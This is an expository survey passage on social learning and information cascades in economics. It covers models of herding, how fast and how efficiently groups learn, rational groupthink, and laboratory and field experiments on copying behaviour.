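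Free riding remains. Keller and Rady's players do not discount the future, and each tries to minimise her total expected shortfall from what a fully informed player would earn. Let s be the safe payoff, m the risky arm's expected payoff at current beliefs, and f the expected payoff of a player who will be told the state before choosing. Let k₀ be the strength of the background signal relative to one player's full-time use of the risky arm. When m is below s, each of N players in the symmetric equilibrium gives the risky arm a share of her time equal to

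((f − s)/(s − m) − k₀) / (N − 1),

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1. The numerator of the fraction is what players could gain by learning the state, and the denominator is the cost of experimenting.

With the payoffs of the main bandit example, f = p, m = 2p − 1 and s = 0. With k₀ = 0.1, two players experiment full-time when their belief is above 0.34, give the risky arm 40% of their time when it is 0.25, and stop when it falls to 0.083. Players who maximised their joint payoff would experiment full-time down to 0.045. Stopping too early no longer causes a permanent mistake, because the background signal keeps providing information.

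Impatient players may gain little from this. In the original example with δ = 0.9, suppose that after the players give up, a free report as informative as one trial arrives once every hundred periods on average. If the arm is good, a successful report will eventually arrive, but the average wait is 500 periods. The prospect of that report is worth about 2% of what the players would gain by learning immediately that the arm is good.

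### Seeing what others earn

In the first herding models, players never see the results of earlier investments. Publishing those results may not prevent wrong herds, because results exist only for projects that people have tried. Cao and Hirshleifer (2002), in *Taking the Road Less Traveled*, give an example with two projects. Everyone knows that project Z yields 1. Project Y yields either 2 or 0, and each player has a private test of Y.

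Suppose Y is good with probability 0.45 and tests are right 70% of the time. If player 1's test is good, she tries Y, and everyone learns from its payoff whether Y is good. If her test is bad, she chooses Z. Player 2 infers her result, so even a good test only raises his probability that Y is good back to 0.45, and he chooses Z too, as does everyone after him. If Y is good, there is therefore a 30% chance that nobody ever tries it. Players then see every payoff, but these only confirm that Z pays 1.

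If both projects are uncertain, players can also get stuck with a bad one. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case from *Taking the road less traveled by* (Cao, Han and Hirshleifer, 2011). Action a pays 1 or −1, action b pays 2 or −2, and all four combinations are equally likely. Suppose each player must choose one action and has a private test of each action that is right 70% of the time. Player 1 chooses b if her test of b is good and a otherwise.

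If both actions are good, player 1 chooses a with probability 0.3. Everyone sees that a pays 1 and infers that her test of b was bad. A player with a good test of b now thinks b is equally likely to be good or bad, so he expects 0 from b and chooses a. Everyone earns 1 forever, although b would pay 2. If a is bad and b is good, players try b unless the first three tests of b are all bad, which happens 2.7% of the time. After that, even a player with a good test expects to lose 1.38 from b, so everyone keeps choosing a and losing 1.

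Cao and Hirshleifer find that noisy payoffs make wrong herds less stable, since a run of bad results can end a herd. But a wrong herd can still start, and may last forever, even after players have tried both projects many times. Talking about private signals does not solve the problem either. If players can learn everything their predecessors know only at a cost, the chain of conversation eventually breaks, however small the cost. Cao and colleagues also find that sharing payoffs can make decisions worse on average. According to the 2002 version, players may herd earlier when they see payoffs, so their choices reveal fewer private signals.

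### Seeing results but not choices

People sometimes see how others fared but not what they did. A farmer may know that her neighbour's crop failed without knowing how he planted it. In *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026), each player has one private signal and sees whether each predecessor succeeded, but not which action he chose. Players can fail to learn the state even though every choice produces a result. If they knew the action behind each result, the results would eventually reveal the state.

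Suppose the right action succeeds with probability 0.75 and the wrong one with probability 0.25. At a public belief of one half, players follow their private signals. With the bounded signals used earlier to explain limit cascades, each player chooses the right action with probability 0.625 in either state. The chance of success is 0.625 × 0.75 + 0.375 × 0.25 = 0.5625 in both states, so later players learn nothing from a success or a failure. Danenberg and Wolitzky prove that a public belief that starts close enough to one half can converge to one half and stay there.

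Better private signals can stop players from learning the truth. If private beliefs always lie between about 0.3 and 0.7, players learn the truth from almost every starting belief. Once the public belief leans slightly one way, most people choose the same action, so its success or failure is informative. If private beliefs can be more extreme, people keep choosing differently and nobody can tell which action produced a success. The public belief can then get stuck, even with the unbounded signals that guarantee learning when players see each other's actions. If it gets stuck at one half, each player with those signals is right 75% of the time, whereas with weaker signals almost everyone would eventually be right.

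As a second example, suppose a disease sickens 90% of unvaccinated children and 20% of vaccinated children if it is highly infectious, and 80% and 10% if it is less so. If the vaccination rate is about 14 percentage points (exactly 1/7) higher when the disease is highly infectious, the overall sickness rate is the same in both cases, and parents learn nothing from it. This can happen only if parents' private information is accurate enough to produce such a difference in vaccination rates.

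These failures depend on results having only two possible values. Danenberg and Wolitzky note that if results can take more than two values, such as different crop yields, players fail to learn the truth only in special cases where each result is exactly as frequent in one state as in another.

### When each player learns only about itself

Private signals may keep arriving without covering everything a player needs to know. In *Decentralized Bayesian learning in dynamic games* (Vasal and Anastasopoulos, 2016), players stay for the whole game and receive repeated noisy signals, but each player's signals concern only its own type, which affects its cost of investing. Whether a player wants to invest depends on the average of everyone's types, so it must infer the others' types from their actions. Vasal and Anastasopoulos show that the players can enter an information cascade in which each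 eventually learns its own type perfectly while its estimates of the others' types stop changing.

For example, suppose three partners each have type 1 or −1, and investing pays if the types add up to more than zero. Each partner believes that each of the others has type 1 with probability 0.9. Even a partner who knows that her type is −1 expects the sum to be 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so she invests. All three therefore invest whatever their types, and nobody learns anything from the others' choices. With probability 0.028, at least two partners have type −1, and all three keep investing in a bad project although each knows her own type.

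## How long wrong choices last

Players who are sure to learn the truth may still learn it too late. In the exit game, almost every firm in a large group eventually made the right choice, but the losses from staying too long in bad markets cancelled the gains from abandoning fewer good ones. When players each move once, a natural measure of delay is the number who choose wrongly before the crowd settles on the right action. Rosenberg and Vieille (2019) use this measure in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning* and call learning *efficient* if the expected number of wrong choices is finite.

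With unbounded signals, the number of wrong choices is finite with probability 1, but the expected number can still be infinite because rare runs of wrong choices can be extremely long.

### How often strong signals must arrive

Let F(x) be the probability that a player's private belief is x or lower, averaged over the two equally likely states. Suppose signals are symmetric, so strong evidence for the high state is as common as strong evidence for the low one. Rosenberg and Vieille prove that learning is efficient exactly when the integral of 1/F(x) from 0 to 1 is finite. F(x) is close to zero when x is close to zero, so the integral is finite only if near-conclusive signals are common enough.

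The integral measures how long a wrong run lasts. Suppose the players start from even odds and the first n all invest. By Bayes' rule, the probability of this run in a bad project is its probability in a good one divided by the public odds after the run. In the earlier unbounded example, the first ten players all invest in a good project with probability 0.65. The public odds are then 21, so the probability that all ten invest in a bad project is 0.65/21, or about 3%.

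Adding up these probabilities for every n gives the expected length of a wrong opening run. Let x be 1 divided by the public odds. When x is small, the next player refuses only if her private belief is below about x, and each investment shrinks x by a fraction of about 2F(x). So x takes about dx/(2xF(x)) investments to cross a small interval dx, and each investment adds an amount proportional to x to the expected length. The x cancels, which leaves the integral of 1/F(x), up to a constant factor. Rosenberg and Vieille show that the expected total number of wrong choices is finite exactly when the expected length of this opening run is.

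In the unbounded example, the private belief is uniformly distributed when we average over the two states, so F(x) = x. The integral of 1/x down to zero is infinite, so learning is inefficient. However, the average number of wrong investments grows very slowly with the number of players. If the project is bad, the opening run contains on average 0.8 wrong investments among the first ten players, 2.3 among the first thousand and 4.5 among the first million, or about 0.73 more for each tenfold increase in players.

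Now let F(x) be the square root of x/2 for x up to 1/2, and 1 − F(1 − x) above that. A player's private belief is then below 0.001 about 2.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% in the uniform case. The integral is 2 over the lower half of the range and less than 1 over the upper half, so it is finite and learning is efficient.

| Distribution of private beliefs | Public odds after 10 investments | Public odds after 100 investments | Chance that the first 100 players all invest in a bad project | Expected length of a wrong opening run |
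|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(x) = x | 21 | 201 | 0.3% | infinite |
| F(x) = √(x/2) near zero | 100 | about 5,700 | 0.01% | 0.5 |

More generally, suppose F(x) is proportional to x^α near zero. A higher α, called the *tail exponent*, means that very strong signals are rarer. Learning is efficient if α is below 1 and inefficient if it is 1 or more. This threshold applies to an endless queue in which every mistake counts equally. If later mistakes count for less, the expected weighted total is always finite, and values of α just above and below 1 give similar results.

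Rosenberg and Vieille also find that learning is equally efficient whether each player sees the whole history of choices or only the previous player's choice.

### A million choices worth eleven signals

Normally distributed signals have thinner tails than any power of x, and players who receive them learn extremely slowly. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, track the logarithm of the public odds, or *log odds*, a convenient scale because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. If players could see one another's signals, the log odds on the truth would grow in proportion to the number of players. When they see only choices, the log odds grow more slowly than that, whatever the signals. With normal signals, the log odds grow only like the square root of the logarithm of the number of players.

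Suppose signals have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if the project is good and 0 if it is bad. The differential equation that Hann-Caruthers and colleagues use then gives public odds in favour of a good project of about 50 to 1 after a thousand investments in a row and about 260 to 1 after a million. An outsider who saw the signals directly would typically reach 260 to 1 after about eleven players' signals.

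Sørensen conjectured in 1996 that the expected time until players stop making mistakes is infinite for every signal distribution. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues prove that this is true for normal signals but not in general, because the expected time is finite if strong signals are common enough. They also prove that, for any signals, players' choices are very unlikely to switch back and forth many times, so delay comes from a few long runs of wrong choices.

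Vives found in 1993 that learning can also slow down in a market where actions are not coarse. In his model, as Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021) describe it in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, many firms share an unknown production cost and learn about it from market prices, which reflect past decisions with some noise. As prices become more informative, each firm relies less on its own information, so its decisions add less information to later prices and learning slows.

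### Paying players to disagree

Brandl and colleagues ask whether a planner could make learning efficient. Their planner sees every choice but no signals, decides what each player learns about earlier choices, and can offer a payment for one of the two actions. Each player earns 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. Signals have a tail exponent of 1 or more, so learning is inefficient without the planner.

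Learning provably stays inefficient unless the planner keeps making offers that come arbitrarily close to 1, the full value of a right choice. These offers add up to an infinite amount, so no finite budget is enough. Controlling what players see doesn't help either, whether the planner shows them everything, only the latest choices or a random selection.

Their proof limits how much progress players can make per mistake. In the unbounded example, when the public belief that the project is good is 0.99, one more investment raises the odds from 99 to 101, or by about 2%, and the chance that the crowd is wrong is 1%. At a belief of 0.9999, these figures are 0.02% and 0.01%. The proportional gain is always about twice the chance of a mistake. For the belief to approach certainty, the proportional gains must add up without limit, so the expected number of mistakes must also grow without limit.

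A player's own signal prevents only some of these mistakes. In the unbounded example, when the information the planner gives her favours the wrong action, her own signal favours it too at least a quarter of the time. Hiding some of the history would make her choice more informative, but it would also make her more likely to be wrong.

With a tail exponent of 1/2, progress per mistake has no such limit. At a public belief of 0.99, one more investment raises the odds by 16%, which is 16 times the 1% chance that the crowd is wrong. At 0.9999, it raises them by 1.4%, about 140 times the 0.01% chance of error.

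Payments can make choices more informative. Suppose the public belief is 0.99 and the planner offers 0.8 to anyone who refuses to invest. The offer raises the cut-off, the private belief below which a player refuses, from 0.01 to 1/12. An investment then raises the public odds from 99 to 117 instead of 101. But at a public belief of 0.9999, the planner would have to offer 0.998 to keep the cut-off at 1/12. If offers have a ceiling below 1, they can raise the cut-off only by a limited factor, and the argument about progress per mistake still applies.

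The planner nonetheless pays very little, because hardly anyone takes the money. In the example, the planner pays the 0.8 with probability 0.85%, so the offer costs 0.007 on average. Brandl and colleagues construct offers that make learning efficient at an expected total cost as small as the planner likes. In the uniform case, the planner can let the cut-off in period t shrink in proportion to t^(−2/3). The information that each choice reveals shrinks at the same rate, and because t^(−2/3) has an infinite sum, the public belief keeps moving fast enough for learning to be efficient. The probability of a payment shrinks like the square of the cut-off, t^(−4/3), which has a finite sum. Scaling down all the cut-offs makes this second sum as small as desired, while the first stays infinite.

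The scheme requires everyone to believe that the planner could repeatedly pay nearly the full value of a right choice. A government with a fixed budget could not make that promise, even though it would probably never have to spend much.

### When distrust helps

A planner who could tell players how to respond to their signals would need no money. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) shows that players may respond suitably without a planner if they underrate one another. In its model, players interpret their own signals correctly but all have the same wrong belief about the tail exponent of other people's signals. A player who believes this exponent is higher than it is thinks others rarely receive very strong signals. She therefore learns less from a long run of identical choices and is more willing to break it.

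Suppose the true exponent is 1, as in the unbounded example, and n players in a row have just invested. The table shows how the chance that the next player refuses shrinks as n grows, leaving out constant factors.

| Exponent players attribute to others | Chance of refusal if the project is bad | Chance of refusal if it is good | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (too much trust) | n^(−1.25) | n^(−2.5) | A wrong herd can last for ever |
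| 1 (correct) | n^(−1) | n^(−2) | Wrong runs end, but their expected length is infinite |
| 1.5 (mild distrust) | n^(−0.67) | n^(−1.33) | Wrong runs end soon, and a right herd can last |
| 2.5 (strong distrust) | n^(−0.4) | n^(−0.8) | Every herd eventually breaks, right or wrong |

A run can last for ever only if these chances have a finite sum, which requires a power below −1. Arieli and colleagues prove that learning is efficient whenever players overestimate the exponent by less than 1, whatever its true value. Given the earlier players' actions, each player would choose better if she judged those players correctly. But her mistake makes her rely too much on her own signal, which reveals more of it to later players.

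When players trust each other too much, permanent wrong herds become possible again, even though signals are unbounded. Unbounded signals therefore guarantee learning only if players also know roughly how common strong signals are. The benefits of mild distrust also depend on the strong assumption that everyone makes the same mistake and knows that everyone else does.

### When signals keep coming

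A player who receives a new signal each period makes only a few mistakes, even alone. Suppose her tests are right 70% of the time. She is most likely to be wrong when good and bad results are nearly balanced. Any particular sequence of t tests with equally many good and bad results has probability (0.7 × 0.3)^(t/2), and there are at most 2^t such sequences. The chance that she is wrong in period t therefore shrinks roughly like

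(2 × √(0.7 × 0.3))^t = 0.917^t = e^(−0.087t).

The number 0.087 is her *learning rate*. If she starts from even odds and always takes the action that looks better, she will make only about 2.6 wrong choices on average, no matter how long she continues. Learning is always efficient in the sense that the expected number of wrong choices is finite, so the question is how much faster players learn by watching others.

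If n players share their signals, they learn n times as fast as one player alone. Harel and colleagues prove that myopic players who see only one another's choices cannot learn faster than a limit that does not depend on n. For tests with accuracy p, the limit is

(2p − 1) × log(p/(1 − p)).

At p = 0.7 this bound is 0.339, or 3.9 times the rate of a player alone. Four players who share their results learn at four times the rate of one, so, as with normal signals, they eventually do better than a group of any size that sees only choices.

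### How agreement hides contrary evidence

Harel and colleagues call the cause *rational groupthink*. With the normal signals from above, each signal in a good project adds 0.5 on average to a player's private log odds that the project is good. Suppose a hundred players see some bad early results and all refuse to invest in a good project. Over time, their own signals turn in favour of the project, but each player sees only their own signals and that everyone else is still refusing.

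In the long run, each other player's refusal to invest lowers a player's log odds that the project is good by only about 0.004 per period, but the 99 refusals together lower them by 0.41 per period. She therefore invests only if her own signals have raised her log odds faster than that. A player whose signals have been 80% as encouraging as those of a typical good project still refuses, and so does every other player with similar signals.

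Only 0.41 is consistent with how the players reason. If players required less evidence before investing, their continued refusal to invest would be a stronger sign that they had none, so the others would require more. If players required more evidence, refusal would be a weaker sign, so the others would require less.

When a lone player makes a mistake, her own signals are misleading. But Harel and colleagues prove that if everyone in a group has refused a good project for a long time, then almost certainly every player's own signals point strongly towards investing. If the players shared their signals, they would all switch to investing immediately.

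| Players | Learning rate if they share signals, relative to one player | Highest possible rate if they see only choices | Evidence needed to break a wrong consensus, as a share of what a good project typically yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.37 | 17% |
| 9 | 9 | 2.25 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.31 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.92 | 98% |

Adding players increases the number who might break a wrong consensus, but it also makes each player more reluctant to do so, which cancels nearly all of the first effect.

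These rates describe what happens after many periods, so they don't show how quickly groupthink sets in. To study this, Harel and colleagues let the group grow while making each signal noisier, so that the group always receives the same amount of information. In a very large group, almost everyone then follows the first period's majority choice for any fixed number of periods. In their numerical example, that choice is right with a probability of at most 0.84, and players are no more accurate ten periods later. If they had shared their signals, they would by then have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

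### Patient players and other networks

Huang and colleagues show that patience does not remove the limit on how fast players learn, even though patient players may give up a little now to learn more from others, as in Migrow's game. The result holds for any discount factor below 1, and even if each player sees only some of the others, as long as a chain of observation links every player to every other. In every equilibrium, the learning rate is at most twice the log odds of the strongest possible signal. If signals are right 90% of the time, this limit is 4.4, compared with 0.51 for a player alone. A thousand players who watch their neighbours therefore learn no faster than ten who share their signals, and at least 99% of the group's information is lost.

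The proof starts from the fact that all players in such a network learn at the same rate in the long run, because each could copy what a neighbour did in the previous period. If this rate were very high, the choices each player sees would be far stronger evidence than her own signals could ever be. Every player would then be in an information cascade, which contradicts the assumption of fast learning. A patient player can still experiment with an action that looks worse while she is unsure, but once she is nearly certain of the state, she would lose more by experimenting than she could gain from what she learned.

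Huang and colleagues also calculate what happens in the first ten periods when myopic players stand in a line and each sees only the two neighbours. In these periods, players in a line of any length are right less often than players in a group of five who share their signals.

The limit would also remain if players were not selfish. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, lets a planner choose every player's strategy and proves that the slowest learner cannot learn faster than a fixed rate. For two-valued tests, this rate is the same (2p − 1) × log(p/(1 − p)). At an accuracy of 0.75, it is 0.549, compared with 0.144 for a player alone. When each player moves only once, however, a planner can make learning efficient for the signals that Arieli and colleagues study.

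Brandl first supposes that players hardly ever refuse a good project. They must then refuse only after sequences of test results that are extremely rare when the project is good. These sequences are more common when the project is bad, but only to a limited extent, because each test result shifts the odds by a limited factor. So if refusals of a good project become rare fast enough, refusals of a bad one also become so rare that, with positive probability, everyone keeps investing in it for ever, which would mean the players are not learning.

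The limit applies to the slowest learner because some players can learn quickly if others give up accuracy. For example, half the players could always follow their latest test result. Their choices would reveal those results to everyone, but would be wrong 30% of the time for ever. The other half could use all these results and learn at a rate that grows with the size of the group.

A planner can bring everyone close to Brandl's limit if the group is large and signals are independent across players. When everyone sees everyone else, the planner has each player follow her own signals if they clearly favour one state and otherwise copy the majority choice of the previous period. Players would not choose this rule themselves, since each would be right more often if she always copied the majority. Brandl gives no useful lower limit on learning speed, only an upper one, so it remains open how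 much faster than a lone player the players must learn in equilibrium.

All of these limits assume that a player's payoff depends only on her own action and the state, so they do not directly cover Basu and colleagues' two firms, which must invest together. They also assume a single best action in each state, and Brandl points out that the limit can disappear if there are two. Suppose a firm can buy its equipment from either of two equally good suppliers, and can also turn the project down in two equally good ways. It can then use its latest test result to choose between equally good options without lowering its payoff, and the other firms can infer the result from its choice. Everyone then learns as fast as if they had shared their test results.

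## What laboratory and field studies show

The players in these models draw exact conclusions from one another's choices. They know which earlier choices revealed a signal and which were copies, and how much evidence everyone else would need before switching. Economists have mostly used laboratory experiments to test whether people reason this way. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and draws the signals, and can therefore work out what a Bayesian would do.

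### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the binary herding model into a game. The experimenter secretly picks one of two urns. Participants take turns privately seeing a ball drawn from that urn, then announcing which urn they think it came from. A correct guess earns money. When the first guesses agree, later participants do best to repeat them regardless of the ball they saw. Anderson and Holt found that such cascades formed in most of the periods in which early guesses leaned clearly one way.

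Outside the laboratory, people may act alike for reasons other than learning from each other. Bikhchandani and colleagues list payoffs that depend on what others do, concern for reputation and a taste for conformity. People may also have read the same report. In the urn game, a guess earns the same whatever the others guess, and participants share no information except their guesses. The experiment still cannot rule out that some participants simply like to agree. It also cannot easily distinguish a Bayesian from someone who follows the majority, because both make the same choice in a cascade.

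Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and added payment schemes, including one that rewarded participants for agreeing with one another. Substantial cascades also formed under that scheme, so a run of identical choices is not enough to tell whether people are learning from one another or merely gain by agreeing.

### Do people copy when it pays?

A participant who follows her own signal against the crowd may be making a mistake, or may rightly suspect that the crowd guessed badly. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments to tell the two apart. For each combination of game, earlier choices and private signal, he counted how often the signal was wrong. If it was wrong more than half the time, participants would have done better on average to follow the earlier choices, whatever the reasoning behind them.

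When participants should have copied others instead of following their own signals, they did so less than half the time. The average participant went against her own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, whereas a Bayesian would do so at any odds above 1 to 1.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, showed that Weizsäcker's method exaggerates the bias. Participants know how accurate their signals are, but his counts depend on how accurate the signals happened to be in the sample. Suppose signals are right two times in three, but by chance first movers in a small experiment get signals that are right only 48% of the time. The counts then imply that first movers should have guessed against their signals, so those who sensibly followed them appear mistaken. Four of the experimental treatments had estimates of this kind.

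They also simulated players who understood the game perfectly but made random slips, mostly when a slip reduced their earnings only a little. In one simulation, these players chose correctly 88% of the time when copying was the more profitable choice, but the counting method would have given a figure of 61%.

They then repeated the analysis with the true signal accuracies on nearly the same data, 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants.

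| | Bayesian | Weizsäcker's method | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often participants copy when copying pays | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Probability that one's own signal is wrong at which half of participants copy | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| The same threshold as odds | 1 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

When following their own signal was the better choice, participants did so 92% of the time and earned 93% of the maximum possible. When copying others was better, they earned 87% of the maximum. The 87% overstates how well they chose, because someone tossing a coin would earn 77% of the maximum if copying were right 65% of the time.

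The bias may also depend on the experiment. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues report finding almost none in a separate study of a single game with nearly 20,000 decisions.

A reluctance to copy can help later players, for the same reason that mild distrust did in the model of Arieli and colleagues. Suppose signals are right 60% of the time and two players have invested. For a third player with a bad signal, the odds that the project is good are 1.5 to 1. A Bayesian would invest, starting a cascade. A player with either of the estimated thresholds would refuse, so her choice would still reveal her signal. If everyone behaved this way and knew it, a herd would start only after a surplus of three signals instead of two, and it would be right with probability 0.77 instead of 0.69. If signals are right 70% of the time, the third player's odds are 2.3 to 1, above both thresholds, so the bias has no effect.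 This calculation treats the average threshold as a fixed rule, although participants differ and make random mistakes.

### Distrust of people who disagree

Most of these experiments let people choose between only two guesses, so they can't measure how much weight people give a signal that agrees with the crowd. Someone with such a signal makes the same guess whether she gives it too much weight or too little.

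In *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2018) asked participants for the probability that a good was worth 100 rather than 0. The two values were equally likely at the start, and each private signal was right 70% of the time. The first participant saw a signal and stated a probability. The second saw that probability and stated their own, then saw a private signal and stated another.

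The median first participant updated as a Bayesian would. Second participants gave the first participant's statement less weight than the signal behind it deserved. When they then considered their own signal, they weighed it correctly if it agreed with their first answer but gave it too much weight if it contradicted that answer.

A Bayesian would not give weight to the other participant's statement and then disregard it after receiving a bad signal, whatever she thinks of him. Suppose she only partly trusts him and puts the probability at 65% after his statement. A bad signal should then lower it to 44%. If she instead decides that he was unreliable and disregards his statement, she will say 30%, based on her signal alone.

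The researchers suggest that participants consider several theories of how sensible the first participant was and choose the one that best fits what they have seen. Suppose the first participant says that a value of 100 is more likely. If he reads signals correctly, his signal was good, and the second participant's signal will be bad with probability 0.42. If he reads signals backwards, his signal was bad, and hers will be bad with probability 0.58. A bad signal therefore makes her doubt him, while a good one makes her trust him more.

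To test this, the researchers asked other participants how likely it was that the first participant had received a good signal. A Bayesian who puts this probability at 90% should lower it only to 87% after receiving a bad signal herself, but participants lowered it substantially. The asymmetry disappeared in a control experiment where one person received both signals, so the bias concerns other people rather than contrary evidence in general. The experiment involves only two people at a time, so it does not show how the bias would affect a long queue.

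### Counting copies as independent evidence

People can also trust a crowd too much if they forget that its members copied one another. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (2018), Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker gave each participant a private number and asked for the sum of that number and the private numbers of everyone who had answered before them. Participants saw the earlier answers but not the earlier private numbers.

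When players moved one at a time, the best strategy was to add their own number to the previous answer, which already included all the earlier numbers. About 75% did this. The other 25% also added earlier answers, so they counted some numbers more than once. The resulting loss was mild.

In another version, four people moved at a time. Suppose the private numbers in the first group are 2, −1, 3 and 1, which add up to 5. If the second group's numbers are 0, 1, −2 and 2, each member should add her own number to 5, so the correct answers are 5, 6, 3 and 7. These answers add up to 21, but that sum includes the first group's total four times. Someone in the third group should subtract 5 three times, which gives 6, and then add her own number. If she adds up all eight answers she can see, she starts from 26 instead of 6.

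Subtracting earlier answers in this way is called anti-imitation. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker found that participants did it 35% of the time when the need for it was clearest, and 16% of the time overall. Late answers were far too extreme, and participants would have earned substantially more on average by ignoring everyone else.

If people made this mistake when investing, strong private signals would no longer guarantee that they escape a wrong herd. In the unbounded example used earlier, a Bayesian who sees ten investments in a row puts the odds on a good project at 21 to 1. A player who thinks that all ten investors relied only on their own signals multiplies the odds by 3 each time and gets 59,049 to 1. If every player reasons this way, there is about a 10% chance that everyone invests in a bad project. For Bayesians, the chance that even the first hundred players all do so is 0.3%.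 Herds would also stop being fragile, because one piece of contrary news could not outweigh what looks like so much independent evidence.

It is unclear how often people mistakenly count copied choices as independent evidence. Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021), in *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, asked participants to state their beliefs in turn after seeing earlier statements and a private signal. The results fitted a model in which people are overconfident in their own signals, not one in which they count copies as independent evidence. The arithmetic in the game where four people move at a time is also unusually hard, so some participants may have understood the problem but been unable to solve it.

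### New evidence every round

The experiment by Agranov and colleagues comes closest to the models in which signals keep arriving. Its 606 participants each played ten of the twenty-guess games we discussed earlier, with red and green balls as signals. They earned $20 if their guess in one randomly chosen round was right and $5 if it was wrong.

Groups of eight that saw only one another's guesses were right 7.6 percentage points more often than people who saw only their own signals. Groups that saw everyone's signals did another 7.8 points better. Watching others closed about half the gap between working alone and pooling all signals, about as much as ideal players do by round 20. People who could see others' guesses did better in round 13 than people working alone did in round 20.

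The effect of group size was also consistent with Harel and colleagues' theory, though the evidence is weaker. When both signals and guesses were public, groups of eight were right 6.5 points more often than groups of four. When only guesses were public, the difference was 0.8 points. That estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, and even ideal players would have gained only about four or five points from the larger group, so the experiment can't clearly distinguish that small benefit from none. Harel and colleagues' limit also concerns the very long run, while these games lasted twenty rounds.

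Contrary to the theory, participants who saw everyone's signals and guesses were right about five percentage points more often than those who saw only the signals. The guesses give no further information to a Bayesian who has seen the signals, and the extra numbers could have been expected to confuse people or encourage herding. The researchers attribute the improvement to people's difficulty in counting. When the two colours had appeared almost equally often, participants who saw only signals chose the more frequent colour 73% of the time, compared with 79% for those who also saw guesses. When one colour was clearly ahead, participants largely ignored others' guesses.

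The five-point estimate is not very precise, with a standard error of 2.8. It comes from comparing eight sessions, half of them in a laboratory, with only three, all online. The researchers found no significant difference between online and laboratory sessions of the same version. They also mention a 2020 experiment by Evdokimov and Garfagnini in which pairs of people guessed repeatedly, and seeing the other person's guesses made no significant difference.

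Agranov and colleagues fit the behaviour with a simple rule. Each participant divides the surplus of red over green signals by roughly the square root of the number of signals. She then looks at the last guess of one other person, chosen at random, and adds a fixed amount if it was red or subtracts it if it was green. The higher the total, the more likely she is to guess red. Suppose a participant sees only guesses and her own signals, and has had ten red signals and six green. With the estimated weights, she guesses red 90% of the time if the other person's last guess was red, and 56% of the time if it was green.

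Someone following this rule does not ask why others chose as they did, or what those others would have chosen with different evidence. In the theory of rational groupthink, players reason precisely about these questions, and that is why their agreement hides contrary evidence. People using the rule can also learn more slowly from others' choices than from the others' signals, but for a different reason. The rule reproduces all the main patterns in the experiment, so these patterns are not evidence that people reason as the theory assumes.

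### When to invest

In *Behavioral Biases in Endogenous-Timing Herding Games*, Ivanov, Levin and Peck (2012) tested the theory of strategic delay on 270 students at Ohio State University. A project returns 10 or 0 with equal probability, and each player has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Investing costs 3.5 or 6.5, depending on the game. Players can invest once, in any round, and each round of waiting reduces the payoff by 10%. The students played in groups of two or ten.

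In the high-cost game, a player with a good signal expects to earn 0.5 by investing immediately. The theory predicts that she has much more to gain by waiting if nine others might reveal their signals than if only one might.

| Players with good signals who invest in the first round | Equilibrium | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| High cost, two players | 49% | 38% |
| High cost, ten players | 7% | 39% |
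| Low cost, two players | 100% | 78% |
| Low cost, ten players | 75% | 79% |

The students did not respond to group size or to other chances to free ride. In a version where costs were private and varied between players, high-cost players should always have waited, since a low-cost partner with a good signal would invest first. In pairs, 35% of high-cost players with good signals invested immediately anyway.

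This impatience reduced players' earnings. Given how the others actually played, a high-cost player with a good signal in a group of ten could have earned about 1.06 on average by waiting and responding well, about twice what she earned by investing immediately. But early investors also gave the others much more information than the theory predicts. On average, about 2.9 of the ten players would invest in the first round in the good state and about 1.5 in the bad state, compared with 0.5 and 0.2 in equilibrium.

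The others made little use of this information. High-cost players with good signals who had waited should have invested after seeing two others invest, but about half still held back after seeing five. Ivanov and colleagues compare this with the reluctance to copy that Weizsäcker found. If risk aversion were the reason, the students who waited in the first round, presumably the more risk-averse ones, should have been more cautious in the second, but they were not. Risk aversion also can't explain why students ignored the size of the group.

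The theory also predicts that investment stops after a round in which nobody invests. But in the high-cost game with two players, 26% of students with good signals invested after seeing their partner hold back. This may not have been a mistake, because most partners with good signals also held back, which made holding back only weak evidence of a bad signal. Based on the observed frequencies, investing at that point was still worth about 0.13 on average.

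Players' choices about when to move may also reveal less than they could. Ivanov and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Ziegelmeyer and others in which two people each received a whole number from −4 to 4 and had to guess whether the sum of their numbers was positive. In equilibrium, people with 4 or −4 guess in the first round, people with 3 or −3 in the second, and so on, so a guess and its timing together reveal the person's number. In the experiment, people with 3s commonly guessed in the first round, as did people with 4s.

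The students responded to simple incentives, investing more often when their signal was good, when costs were low and when more people had already invested. But a theory of delay depends on players calculating what they will learn by waiting, and most of its predictions about how that changes from one game to another failed. Since players invested too early and then responded too little, the experiment supports neither the long waits nor the sudden surges predicted by Chamley and Gale's model.

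### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Field researchers can't see people's private signals, so they need another way to rule out a common cause when people act alike. One way is to create the behaviour that others might copy. In a 1969 experiment by Milgram, Bickman and Berkowitz, which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, the experimenters' assistants stood and stared upward, and passers-by stopped to look as well. Since there was nothing to see, the passers-by must have been responding to the assistants. They may have inferred that there was something worth seeing or just wanted to join in.

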